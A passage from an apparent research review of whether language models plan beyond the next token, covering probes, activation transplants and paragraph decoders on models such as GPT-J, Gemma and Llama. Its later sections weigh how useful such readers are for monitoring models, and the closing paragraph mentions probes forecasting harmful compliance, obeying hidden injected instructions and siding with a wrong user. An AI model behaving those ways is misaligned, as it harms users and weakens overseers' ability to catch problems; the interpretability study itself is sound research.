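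- **direct:** ∇L_i − ∇L_i^sg
- **pre-cached:** Σ_{j>i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^sg)
- **shared:** Σ_j ∇L_j^sg

The direct component comes from the next-token prediction at position i, and the pre-cached component comes from later predictions that use r through attention. The shared component bypasses r but still changes r by updating the weights that compute it. When the three components are added, the stop-gradient terms cancel, which leaves the full gradient.

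To find out which component produced a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model and use a linear probe to find the feature's direction. They then repeat the training run with the same starting weights and data order. At each step they measure how far each component moves the feature towards its final value, and add up these "influences" over the run.

The first experiments used two toy tasks. In Majority, the model reads ten random tokens and then continues with the most frequent one. In Conditioned Majority, it continues with the token that most often came right after "A". To solve the second task, the model can first mark every token that follows an "A" and then count the marked tokens. Neither the running majority nor the mark helps the model predict the next token while it is reading, because that token is random.

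Rofin and colleagues switched off pre-caching by using myopic training, and circuit sharing by giving the model separate weights for the first ten positions. Probes recovered the useless features worst when both mechanisms were off, and better when either was allowed. Majority needs only one attention step, and even the model with neither mechanism solved it 96% of the time. In Conditioned Majority, ordinary models got the first answer right at least 99% of the time and myopic models only 76%. The mark never helps with an immediate prediction, so myopic training does not reward producing it. For this task, the influence measure indicated that the mark came from pre-caching when the model had separate weights, but it showed no clear pattern in the standard model, which may have learned a shortcut.

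The board game Othello is a more realistic case. Earlier researchers had trained transformers on lists of moves and found that probes could recover the board from the hidden states, but others found these internal boards fragile. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model on random games and classified each occupied square as useful for the next prediction if changing the owner of its piece would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Probes recovered the useful squares better, and the difference increased with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each component.

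| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The model represents the useless squares less well because they get no clear direct training signal. It represents them at all mostly because of circuit sharing, and to a lesser extent because of pre-caching. These figures come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares, but they show why finding information that is irrelevant to the next token is not by itself evidence of pre-caching. The model's representation of the useless squares could be used to forecast later moves, even though most of the training signal that produced it had nothing to do with preparing for those moves at that position.

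### Pre-cached features and later words

Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google, Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They delete a feature w from the state at position i and measure d_j, the resulting shift in the model's probabilities for the token at position j. The ratio of later effects to the immediate effect is

Q(w) = Σ_{j>i+1} d_j / d_{i+1}

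A high Q(w) means that the feature mainly affects later tokens. Rofin and colleagues show that Q(w) approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence if the model fits its data perfectly and the changes are small. Q(w) describes only models close to the finished one, not all of training.

Q(w) was computed for 14,565 features. A feature for the article "An" had a value of 0.011, so deleting it changed almost nothing beyond the next token. A feature for class and method definitions in code had a value above 13,000. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were unusually common among both the highest and lowest values.

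If later text is predictable because of pre-caching, linear maps trained to predict it should rely most on features with a high Q(w). Rofin and colleagues trained such maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from Gemma's states, then measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps mainly used. This alignment correlated negatively with Q(w) at every distance, so the maps relied less on the more pre-cached features. Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis".

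This is good evidence that when a linear map recovers a word a few tokens ahead from a model of this size, it is most likely using information that the model was already using for the next word. But a negative correlation doesn't mean that pre-cached features contribute nothing, and larger models may differ. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on tasks such as choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming, and only those with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently.

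The test can also miss pre-caching when the model stores an intermediate value rather than a prediction. In the sine task, each stored sine is one of ten equal contributions to a later sum, so it accounts for only a tenth of the variation in that sum. It would therefore be a poor predictor of the later output, although the model computed it only for later use. Pre-caching and predictable later text can thus each occur without much of the other.

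### Keeping track of a hidden process

Much of what a state contains about later text may come from working out what kind of text the model is reading. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, study this with hidden Markov models. These are processes that move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after seeing token x is

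η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

Each entry of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that the process emits x and moves from one given state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of their examples repeats a pattern of three tokens: a 0, a 1, and a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the text starts gives each position a probability of one third. If the first token is 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random digit. If the next token is 1, the first must have been the fixed 0, because the random digit is always followed by a 0. The observer then knows that a random digit comes next.

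| Tokens seen | Belief about the next position (fixed 0, fixed 1, random) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. If a predictor discarded this difference because it didn't matter yet, it would have to work it out again one token later. Shai and colleagues argue that a model has to keep such distinctions to predict as well as possible throughout a text. A reader that finds the third belief in a model's state can predict the token after next with certainty, although the model does not aim to produce a 0.

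Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer of this process can reach 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. They then fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the correct beliefs. Distances between beliefs in the model's representation matched the correct distances closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The map worked only when given activations from all layers together, so a method that reads only one layer could have missed the information.

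Next-token training doesn't guarantee that a transformer will store such a summary, because attention lets it look up earlier tokens when it needs them. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, where they define a belief state as any function of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. To encourage compact summaries, they add a second training objective, in which the current state and the next token must be enough to predict the next state. Any state that identifies its whole prefix already meets their definition of a belief state, so meeting it doesn't show that the beliefs are easy to decode. The linear map of Shai and colleagues is evidence that training put the beliefs in a form that a simple decoder can use.

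Those experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and at most three different tokens. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while adding one of eight directions to its activations. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new model with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone. A linear probe on its states identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew the process and Gemma's probabilities. Another model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, scored 52% on the same documents. So most of the success came from recognising the current direction, and only a little from learning how directions follow one another. The evidence is weaker for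 models trained on natural text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a few groups of features in Gemma-2-9B that behave like belief states, and calls the findings preliminary.

If language models track hidden variables in this way, a reader can predict a lot without finding a plan. From a state that records "this is a recipe, and the ingredients are finished", it can predict that an oven temperature is likely in the next few sentences. The model may have pre-cached that information, since it might not help with the next word. This account is also compatible with planning. Human writers plan, so the hidden variables behind their text include their plans, and a model that continues a poem may need to estimate which rhyme the poet has in mind. When the model writes the poem itself, that estimate could guide its words much as a plan would. Testing whether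 it does requires intervening on the state, as Ma and Rui did for rhymes.

### Training on whole responses

All these results concern models trained on next-token prediction. In this training, the earlier words come from existing text, so a later loss can change how the model represents an earlier word but not the word itself. Developers now often train models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole response and receives a reward for it. A common method, policy gradient, makes every token of a well-rewarded response more likely, including early tokens whose benefit appears only much later. Reinforcement learning can therefore favour a word because of the text it leads to, which next-token prediction cannot do.

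It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning produces more planning in the hidden states. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) credits reinforcement learning with a major advance in planning, but by planning it means the ability to solve long, structured tasks, which a model could improve in more than one way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that the outcome depends heavily on what the model could already produce. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, one fine-tuned version produced the target text 42.8% of the time before reinforcement learning began. The original model and another fine-tuned version started at 0.0% and never produced it during training, so there was nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning might likewise strengthen planning that a model already does occasionally but fail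 to create it where it is absent. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured outputs and not hidden states. A more direct test would compute Q(w) and repeat the look-ahead comparison on the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

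## Reading the continuation directly out of a hidden state

The most direct version of the test is to predict the upcoming words themselves from a hidden state. Pal and colleagues (2023) predicted up to four tokens, and Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) predicted whole paragraphs. Both teams' methods did much better than chance. How much we can conclude about the target model depends on what the methods received besides the hidden state and which baselines they were compared with.

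### Four readers for the next few tokens

Pal and colleagues used GPT-J-6B as their target model. It has 28 layers, and its hidden states are vectors of 4,096 numbers. Let h be the state at the last prefix token after some layer, and let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens that follow it. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", x₁ is "New", x₂ is "York" and x₃ is "City". The reader skips N tokens, so it predicts "New" at N = 0 and "York" at N = 1. The cases that matter here are N ≥ 1.

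Two of the four readers are linear maps. One goes straight from the state to a score for each of the 50,400 entries in the vocabulary:

ŷ_N = softmax(g(h))

The other predicts the final-layer state that GPT-J will compute N tokens later, and then applies D, the model's own unembedding step:

ŷ_N = D(f(h))

The second map reuses D, so it has about 17 million weights to learn instead of about 206 million. Pal and colleagues trained a separate map for each layer and each value of N, using 100,000 token positions.

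The third reader is a transplant. GPT-J runs on a generic prompt c, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the researchers overwrite the state at the prompt's last token, h_c, with h at the same layer:

ŷ_0 = G(c | h_c ← h)

G is the whole model. The layers above the insertion point process the inserted state as if it belonged to the prompt. This needs no training, but the prompt matters. Pal and colleagues tried four prompts.

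A transplant can fail because the prompt doesn't bring out what the state contains. The fourth reader therefore learns its prompt. In place of words, it uses ten vectors that training adjusts while all of GPT-J's weights stay fixed. Training minimises

KL(ŷ_N ; y_N)

where y_N is the distribution that GPT-J produced in the original context. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. Ten vectors amount to 40,960 adjustable numbers, so the learned prompt has far less room to memorise its training data than either linear map. It does, however, have the rest of GPT-J to work with, including everything GPT-J has learned about which words follow "New".

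### What the four readers recovered

The table shows how often each reader's top token, predicted from layer 14 states, matched GPT-J's own at N = 1. Pal and colleagues report the results separately for short and long final prefix tokens. The last column averages the two results, weighted by how many of the 1,000 test positions had each kind of token.

| Reader | Last token under 4 characters | Last token of 4 or more | All |
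|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 26.5% | 23.9% | 25% |
| Linear map to the later state | 24.9% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Transplant, fixed prompt | 21.8% | 18.0% | 20% |
| Transplant, learned prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% | 49% |

Pal and colleagues also built a bigram model by counting word pairs in 900,000 documents, and it scored 20.1%. At layer 14, the fixed prompt did no better than the bigram model, the linear maps beat it by about five points, and the learned prompt more than doubled its score. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the other methods because the learned prompt did best at this layer, but all four methods of reading the states used the same ones. Someone who had tried only the fixed prompt might have concluded that the states contain almost nothing about "York".

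The learned prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read from the last layer. Pal and colleagues infer that the middle layers encode the later tokens, but the method could also produce this peak. A state from an early layer contains little information about the prefix, and a state inserted near the top has few layers left to process it. A transplant might therefore work best in the middle even if the upper layers encoded just as much about the later tokens.

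Accuracy also rose steeply with GPT-J's confidence in its next token. At N = 1, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time when that confidence was below 30%, 57% when it was 30–60%, 77% when it was 60–90%, and 95% when it was above 90%. Pal and colleagues suggest trusting the learned prompt's predictions mainly when the model is confident. They also measured accuracy on names of several tokens, like "New York City", which a model might store as a unit. Accuracy on these names was 44%, 42% and 37% at N = 1, 2 and 3, about the same as on other text or slightly lower, so they did not account for most of the successes.

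### Easy text and supplied answers

Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. This filter removes many of the positions where the model was unsure, which are the ones where the reader was least accurate, so accuracy would probably be lower on unfiltered text. The 49% therefore means little unless it is compared with a baseline measured on equally easy text.

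The second choice matters more. To predict a later token, the transplant readers receive the true tokens in between:

ŷ_N = G(c, x₁, …, x_N | h_c ← h)

When the target is "York", the prompt continues with "New", and when the target is "City", it continues with "New York". The linear maps get only the state. Part of the learned prompt's lead over them may come from this extra text, so the table doesn't show that transplants are better at extracting information from the state.

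At N = 1 the bigram model is a reasonable check, because it also uses the token just before the target. The gap between 20% and 49% suggests that the state adds a lot to what can be predicted from "New" alone. At N = 3 the reader has three true tokens, but Pal and colleagues have no baseline that uses the same three. They could have made one by keeping the learned prompt and the true tokens but replacing the state with one from an unrelated text. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from the state.

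The supplied tokens may also explain why accuracy falls so slowly with distance. Each figure is measured with all the earlier answers filled in. A reader working from the state alone would have to predict every token in turn, and one early mistake could make the later predictions wrong. If successes on names at N = 1, 2 and 3 were independent, the reader would get all three right only about 7% of the time. They are probably not independent, so the real figure may be a good deal higher, but it can't be calculated from the published accuracies. The learned prompt results support the claim that one state helps GPT-J predict later tokens when it can also see the tokens in between, which is narrower than the headline claim about a single hidden state.

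### Future Lens on newer models

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* applies the linear reader to three newer small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B. The reader takes the hidden state just before the model writes "a" or "an" and predicts the word after the article. The method supplies no intermediate token, so it avoids the problem with the transplants. In the late layers, the true word was among the reader's top five predictions about 90% of the time.

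The filter is stricter than in the original study, because the model must have correctly predicted both the article and the word after it. But the high score doesn't come just from selecting easy text, because the reader did much worse on random tokens that passed the same filter. The later word is easiest to read where the choice of the next token depends on it, which fits the evidence that linear readers mostly pick up information already useful for the next token. The paper also runs the map in reverse to find a direction in the earlier state that corresponds to the later word's first sound. Changing the state along that direction switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers.

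Another approach is to change the target model. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from the observation that ordinary models already contain a large amount of information about later tokens. To draw it out, the paper fine-tunes these models with added mask tokens, placeholders at which the model learns to predict several later tokens at once. It measures success by speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having the model draft several tokens ahead and keep only those that pass a check against its normal predictions. The method can't show whether a single state contains that information, because the model still has access to the whole prefix. Fine-tuning may also teach the model to make predictions that it didn't make before.

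### Patchscopes and SelfIE

Ghandeharioun and colleagues showed that many methods for reading hidden states, including the transplants of Pal and colleagues, are versions of one procedure, which inserts a hidden state into a model as it processes a prompt. A researcher can choose the prompt, the layer and the model, as well as the position in the prompt and a function that transforms the state before it is inserted. The logit lens is another version, which moves a state from a middle layer to the last layer without transforming it.

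Patchscopes uses different prompts to extract different information from a hidden state. One prompt lists a few random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, which encourages the model to repeat whatever the researcher inserts at the end. From layer 10 upwards, this method predicted the model's next token better than the logit lens or the tuned lens in all four models tested. Another prompt asks for a description. Given states from successive layers at the end of "Alexander the Great", the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and then Alexander. SelfIE, which Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced in 2024, is a similar method that inserts a state at placeholder tokens and has the model summarise the "message" there or answer questions about it.

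A correct description of Alexander concerns words the model has already processed, so it is not evidence that the hidden state encodes the continuation. Testing for later text requires a prompt that lets the model continue writing.

### From a few tokens to a paragraph

The simplest such prompt is an empty one. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) had Gemma 2 9B write about one topic and then another, separated by a blank line, which the tokeniser represents as a single double-newline token. The researchers copied the states at this token from every layer and inserted them at the double newline in a second run, whose prompt was only a start marker and a double newline. The model then wrote a paragraph with no access to the original text except through those states.

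The model turns the final layer's state into its next token, so copying every layer gives the model the paragraph's first token almost directly. To account for this, Pochinkov and colleagues gave an unmodified copy of the model the same blank prompt plus the first one or two tokens of the true paragraph. The table shows how far the resulting texts were from the original, measured as one minus the cosine similarity.

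| Start of the paragraph | Mean distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.973 |
| Blank prompt and one true token | 0.616 |
| Blank prompt and two true tokens | 0.303 |
| Transplanted states | 0.214 |

The transplant did better than revealing two tokens by a statistically clear margin, but revealing two tokens had already closed most of the gap. There were only 20 pairs of topics, and the opening words of a short paragraph often name its topic. Informal trials with dozens of more complex topics suggest that the extra information was limited. When the original paragraph was about alternative energy storage, the transplants produced text about alternative energy sources such as solar and wind power, without mentioning storage. In another trial, the original paragraph was about recent findings in astrophysics, but the transplant produced one about recent advances in artificial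 intelligence.

### ParaScopes

The 2025 study used more varied text and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Pochinkov and colleagues had another model turn educational web pages into writing prompts. Each prompt specified a type of document, a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. Llama then wrote the documents, and the researchers saved its residual stream at every double newline. They call any method that decodes the next paragraph from these states a ParaScope.

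Pochinkov and colleagues' transplant follows the 2024 recipe and lets the model generate up to 128 tokens. Their linear map takes the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of the last 12 layers, rescales them, and predicts a SONAR vector of 1,024 numbers. SONAR is a text autoencoder, which can turn a short text into a vector and the vector back into nearly the same text. They trained the map on 100,000 examples and used SONAR's decoder to turn its predictions into paragraphs. A neural network did not do appreciably better than the linear map. SONAR itself loses little, since true paragraphs kept a similarity of 0.94 to the originals after passing through its encoder and decoder.

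To give the scores reference points, they again gave a model with a blank prompt the first 1, 5 or 10 true tokens. If the next section is headed "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup", the first five tokens are the formatting mark and "Simple Recipe for an", which show that a recipe is coming but not that it is for soup. They dropped any paragraph if the revealed tokens made up more than half of it.

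| Source of the paragraph | Embedding similarity | Related subject area | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | 55% | 17% |
| Transplant | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Regenerated from the full prefix | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The 55% comes from an earlier write-up by Pochinkov and colleagues, whose other results are very close to those in the paper. A blank prompt with no revealed tokens scored 0.20 on similarity and matched the subject area 4% of the time. By the weaker standard of sharing some basic detail, the transplant succeeded 52% of the time, the linear map 57%, and five revealed tokens 55%.

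Pochinkov and colleagues summarise this as information equivalent to five or more tokens of future text, but the equivalence is rough. With a different embedding model, the transplant scored 0.33, well below the 0.44 for five revealed tokens, while the linear map scored 0.51. Some revealed tokens also make the rest of the text much easier to predict than others do. Five tokens of a recipe title, for example, help more than the first five of "In conclusion, the concept of". Ten revealed tokens scored lower than five on subject area, at 51%, perhaps because the filter left a different set of paragraphs for each baseline.

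Examples show how the two readers fail. One original paragraph advised people to identify their migraine triggers. The linear map produced a repetitive paragraph about managing migraine symptoms, and the transplant produced a fluent one about sleep. Another original described a poetry conference held in Toronto in 2015. The linear map's paragraph described one in Cologne in 2019, and the transplant produced a template with "[Year]", "[Location]" and "[Field]" in place of the specifics. In a third case, the transplant's paragraph and the original both began "In conclusion, the concept of", but one was about meritocracy and the other was about nothingness.

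The linear map scores poorly on detail partly because its text is badly written. According to the earlier write-up, only 1.9% of its paragraphs were mostly coherent, compared with 53.0% of the transplant's. The linear map predicts a vector, and if that vector is slightly wrong, the decoder may produce garbled text even when the subject is right. The transplant uses Llama's normal writing ability, so its output is readable, but it can also fill gaps with plausible inventions. A judge that credits only details shared with the original will ignore most of these inventions, though some could match by luck.

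Both readers also use late layers, which contain the next token. Pochinkov and colleagues roughly estimated how much this matters in a 42-layer model. They prompted the model to write about cleaning a house and then about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They built hybrid states from the lower layers of one run and the upper layers of the other, and checked which topic the model then wrote about. Swapping the first 25 layers changed little. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, changing similarity by 0.15 to 0.25. The output layer alone added about 0.1, which they attribute to the first token. The test used a single pair of topics, but it suggests that most of the transplanted information was in the middle-to-late layers and not just in the next token.

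### Outlines of whole documents

Pochinkov and colleagues also trained the linear map to predict an outline of the whole document from the states at the newline just after the prompt. A larger model summarised each document in a few bullet points, and SONAR encoded the summaries as targets. The decoded outlines were much worse than the decoded paragraphs. The outline for a document about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about three and a half feet tall, described "small-scale dinosaurs". In another outline, the quantum uncertainty principle became the "quantum involution principle".

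This result is hard to use as evidence about planning. The prefix already contained the document's subject, because the writing prompt stated the title and topics, but the reader matched that subject at least moderately only 54% of the time. If it often can't recover a subject that the prompt names, its failure to recover the document's details doesn't show that the model had not planned them. SONAR may contribute to these failures, since its designers built it for sentences and the outlines were lists with several levels.

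### When the next topic becomes readable

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph appears. They had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on different topics and transplanted the states from each token within ten positions of the break. They then generated 64 texts per position and compared them with the true second paragraph. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

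In one pair, the first paragraph was about blockchain and the second about ancient Mayan architecture. Before the break, the transplants scored 0.45 to 0.55 against the blockchain paragraph and 0.05 to 0.15 against the Mayan one. At the break, they scored 0.20 to 0.30 against the blockchain paragraph and 0.50 to 0.60 against the Mayan one. Pochinkov and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the model is "relatively myopic" and focuses on the paragraph it is writing.

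But the model had been told the second topic from the start. According to the earlier write-up, the instructions were to write a paragraph about X, then one about Y, without mentioning either by name. If states identify their prefixes, as the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies, then Y was recoverable in principle from every state in the first paragraph, although the transplant revealed it only at the break.

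The transplant method could account for much of this. The model continues from the inserted state, and a sentence about blockchain naturally continues with more about blockchain. Even if the state contained "architecture comes next" in a form that a probe would find easily, the model would still finish the blockchain sentence first. By the time it reached a new paragraph, it would have no instructions to attend to. A better test for early information would be to train a probe to identify the second topic from states in the first paragraph, using prompts that pair the same first topic with different second topics.

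Another explanation is that attention retrieves the topic, Y, from the instructions at the double newline. The instructions stay in the context, so copying Y into every earlier state would help little. A follow-up experiment supports this. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced tokens near the break with a double newline, so that the paragraph appeared to end early or late. When the false break came five tokens early, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, far above the 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. When it came five tokens late, similarity was 0.31. The results varied widely from token to token, and the researchers conclude that a double newline can sometimes prompt the model to prepare the next paragraph but doesn't do so in general.

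This is discouraging for anyone hoping to monitor a model, whichever explanation is right. A reader that recovers the next paragraph only at the break gives at most one paragraph's warning. It also doesn't show whether the model is steering toward a later point in the text. In the earlier write-up, Pochinkov and colleagues distinguish explicit steering, where the model represents a later state of the text and would return to it if pushed off course, from implicit steering, where the model follows learned patterns from one step to the next and could end up somewhere else after a push. They consider the evidence for explicit steering in the 3B model weak and the evidence for implicit steering relatively strong. Neither reader can distinguish the two, because neither disturbs the original run to test whether the model returns to its course.

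### The missing reader of the text

Neither study compares its readers with an equally strong reader of the prefix. The bigram model of Pal and colleagues uses only one token. GPT-J given the full prefix would reproduce its own greedy continuation exactly, so it would be a ceiling rather than a useful baseline. A more informative comparison would give GPT-J only the last five, ten or twenty tokens of the prefix and find out how many it needs to match the learned prompt. If it needed fifty tokens instead of three, the state at "in" would be a rich summary of the passage rather than little more than the recent words.

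The revealed-token baselines of Pochinkov and colleagues don't fill this gap either. They show how similar the decoded paragraph is to the true one, but not whether the reader could have predicted it as well from the words before the break. Regenerating from the full prefix uses those words, but the whole model is a far more powerful reader than a linear map, so the score of 0.82 can't show whether the hidden states make the next paragraph easier to predict for a reader of limited power. To test this, Pochinkov and colleagues could have trained the same kind of linear map on an embedding of the prefix, with the same target paragraphs. Since the prompts gave the title and topics, such a map might match the subject area quite often.

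*Using Base-LCM to Monitor LLMs*, an exploratory write-up, comes close to providing this baseline. It trains models to predict paragraphs written by the same Llama model from text alone. Each predictor receives the SONAR vectors of the prompt and any earlier paragraphs, and outputs a SONAR vector for the next one. Given only the prompt, a small two-layer predictor produced vectors with an average similarity of 0.53 to those of the true paragraphs, of which there were up to 19. The average was 0.78 for the first paragraph, which was often a title specified in the prompt. Making the predictor 48 times larger raised the overall average only to 0.54.

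The 0.53 isn't comparable to the linear ParaScope's 0.55. One measures similarity between SONAR vectors and the other between vectors from a different embedding model, and unrelated texts may score higher in one than in the other. The documents and the sampling temperature also differ. Both predictors output SONAR vectors, so it would be easy to compare them fairly by training and scoring them on the same paragraphs. If the text-only model did as well as the linear ParaScope, the states at the break would give a monitor little that it couldn't get from the prompt.

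Until someone runs that comparison, both studies are compatible with a model that has only kept a good summary of the text so far. They do show that the summary is in a usable form, which the theorem about unique states doesn't guarantee. A linear map can extract some of it, and so can the model's own later layers without extra training. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* gives a hint of how the comparison might turn out. It used probes on four larger models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, to predict types of story event instead of wording. The probes did better than guessing from base rates for at least the next four events, but they beat both text-only predictors only for the next one.

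## Predicting properties of a response before it is written

A reader that has to reproduce the wording of a paragraph can fail even when the state contains its gist. An alternative is to predict one property of the whole response, such as its length, the answer it will reach or whether it will be a refusal. Such a property is easy to score because it has a definite value, and a small probe can predict it. However, the prompt alone is often enough to predict the property. For example, we can expect "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" to get a longer response than a question about the capital of France without using hidden states.

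### Six properties of a response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, define a property as a function g(y) of the response y, such as its length in tokens. They train a probe to predict g(y) from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They say the model plans its response if the probe's predictions are "non-trivial". This definition of planning requires only that the property can be decoded from the hidden states, and they leave the question of causes to future work.

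| Property | Prompt | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An ordinary user request | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | A maths problem to solve in numbered steps | Number of steps |
| Story character | An opening sentence and a request to add an animal | Which of four animals appears |
| Final answer | A multiple-choice question and a request to explain first | Which of five options the model picks |
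| Answer confidence | A difficult multiple-choice question | Whether the model's answer is correct |
| Factual consistency | A true or false claim to discuss and then judge | Whether the model's verdict fits the facts |

"Answer confidence" is a misleading name, since the probe predicts whether the model will be right and not how sure it is.

The target models were four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, and their base versions. All used greedy decoding. Each probe was a neural network with one hidden layer, and Dong and colleagues searched for the best combination of probe width and target-model layer. Scores stopped improving at small widths: about 8 units for the two properties that involve correctness, 16 for length and reasoning steps, and 32 for the animal and the final answer.

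For length, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.80 to 0.85 in the chat models and 0.41 to 0.64 in the base models. For reasoning steps it was 0.67 to 0.82 in the chat models and 0.63 to 0.84 in the base models. Dong and colleagues suggest that models need fine-tuning to develop plans for the structure of a response. The length results fit this, but for reasoning steps the base version of Qwen2 scored slightly higher than the chat version.

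The other four properties are categories, and Dong and colleagues balanced them so that random guessing would be right 25% of the time for the animal, 20% for the final answer and 50% for the last two. The probes beat these rates in both kinds of model and kept some of their accuracy on new datasets. When Dong and colleagues trained a length probe on one collection of requests and tested it on another, the correlation fell to 0.47–0.64 for the chat models and 0.23–0.35 for the base models. Much of the original score therefore depended on patterns particular to one collection of requests.

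Dong and colleagues compared ten chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to study the effect of size. Within each family, the probes predicted length and the story's animal better in larger models. The pattern didn't hold across families, and the overall trend lines are shallow, with slopes of 0.019 for the animal and 0.042 for length. Dong and colleagues conclude that planning ability grows with size. But larger models also have longer state vectors, which give a probe more inputs, and their responses may be more regular, in which case a reader of the prompt would also predict them better.

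### What the prompt gives away

Dong and colleagues did guard against one shortcut, which is to predict the property from the next token alone. For example, if a model answers yes-or-no questions in the language of the question, a probe could tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting that the first token will be French. They asked the models to explain before answering, and they discarded stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words. These precautions stop the next token from revealing the property, but the prompt could still reveal it.

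Some of the properties that Dong and colleagues predicted can be guessed at least partly from the prompt. One of their multiple-choice questions asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the options include "grocery cart" and "mouth", so the model's choice is easy to guess. The number of steps in a solution depends largely on the number of operations in the problem, and an obscure medical question is more likely to produce a wrong answer than an easy one. The animal, too, may depend on the opening sentence. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing and, for length and the animal, with the models' own estimates when asked, which were much less accurate than the probes. They didn't train a separate model to predict these properties from the prompt's text, so their scores don't show how much the hidden states add to it. For length, the text may be enough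 for a fairly good prediction. Engineers who schedule requests on servers already predict length with a separate small model, in work that *How Much is Left?* (2026) cites. *How Much is Left?* reports that language models encode the remaining length of their output linearly, but this doesn't show whether a model given only the text could predict it as well.

Another problem is that the headline scores combine predictions made at the end of the prompt with predictions made partway through the response. To get more examples, Dong and colleagues cut responses off several tokens before the key information appeared and used the hidden states at the cut. In one of their sample responses, the model writes "he would go to a populated area" and then picks option B, "populated areas". If that response is cut just before the letter, the remaining text already gives the answer. For reasoning steps, the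 label is the number of steps remaining, which is easy to predict near the end of a solution. Dong and colleagues kept each cut response in the same part of the data as its original, which prevents leaks between training and test sets, but the test sets still contain cut responses.

Dong and colleagues reported accuracy at successive points in the response for two properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer. Accuracy was high at the start, so the probes can predict these two properties before the model writes anything. It fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret the dip as a phase when the model concentrates on local wording. A simpler explanation is that the probes were trained mainly on states from the two ends of a response and transferred poorly to the middle. Training a new probe at each point would test this.

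A summary for general readers compares the models to improvising actors and claims that they "create secret blueprints before they start writing". The experiments don't support a claim this strong, because a state that encoded only the question and its difficulty could produce many of the same scores.

### Forecasting a decision during reasoning

Kortukov and colleagues sampled responses instead of decoding greedily, so their probe predicts the probability of a behaviour. They obtained the correct probabilities as follows:

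1. Sample ten responses to a prompt and split each into sentences.
2. Cut a response after a given sentence and let the model finish it at least ten times.
3. Record the fraction of these endings that show the behaviour.
4. Repeat for every sentence, and train a linear probe to predict the fraction from the hidden state at the end of the sentence.

They did this for six behaviours in four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the behaviours were choices between two stated options, such as a small reward now or a larger one later. The other three were complying with a harmful request, obeying an instruction hidden in the input, and siding with a user whom most human readers had judged to be in the wrong.

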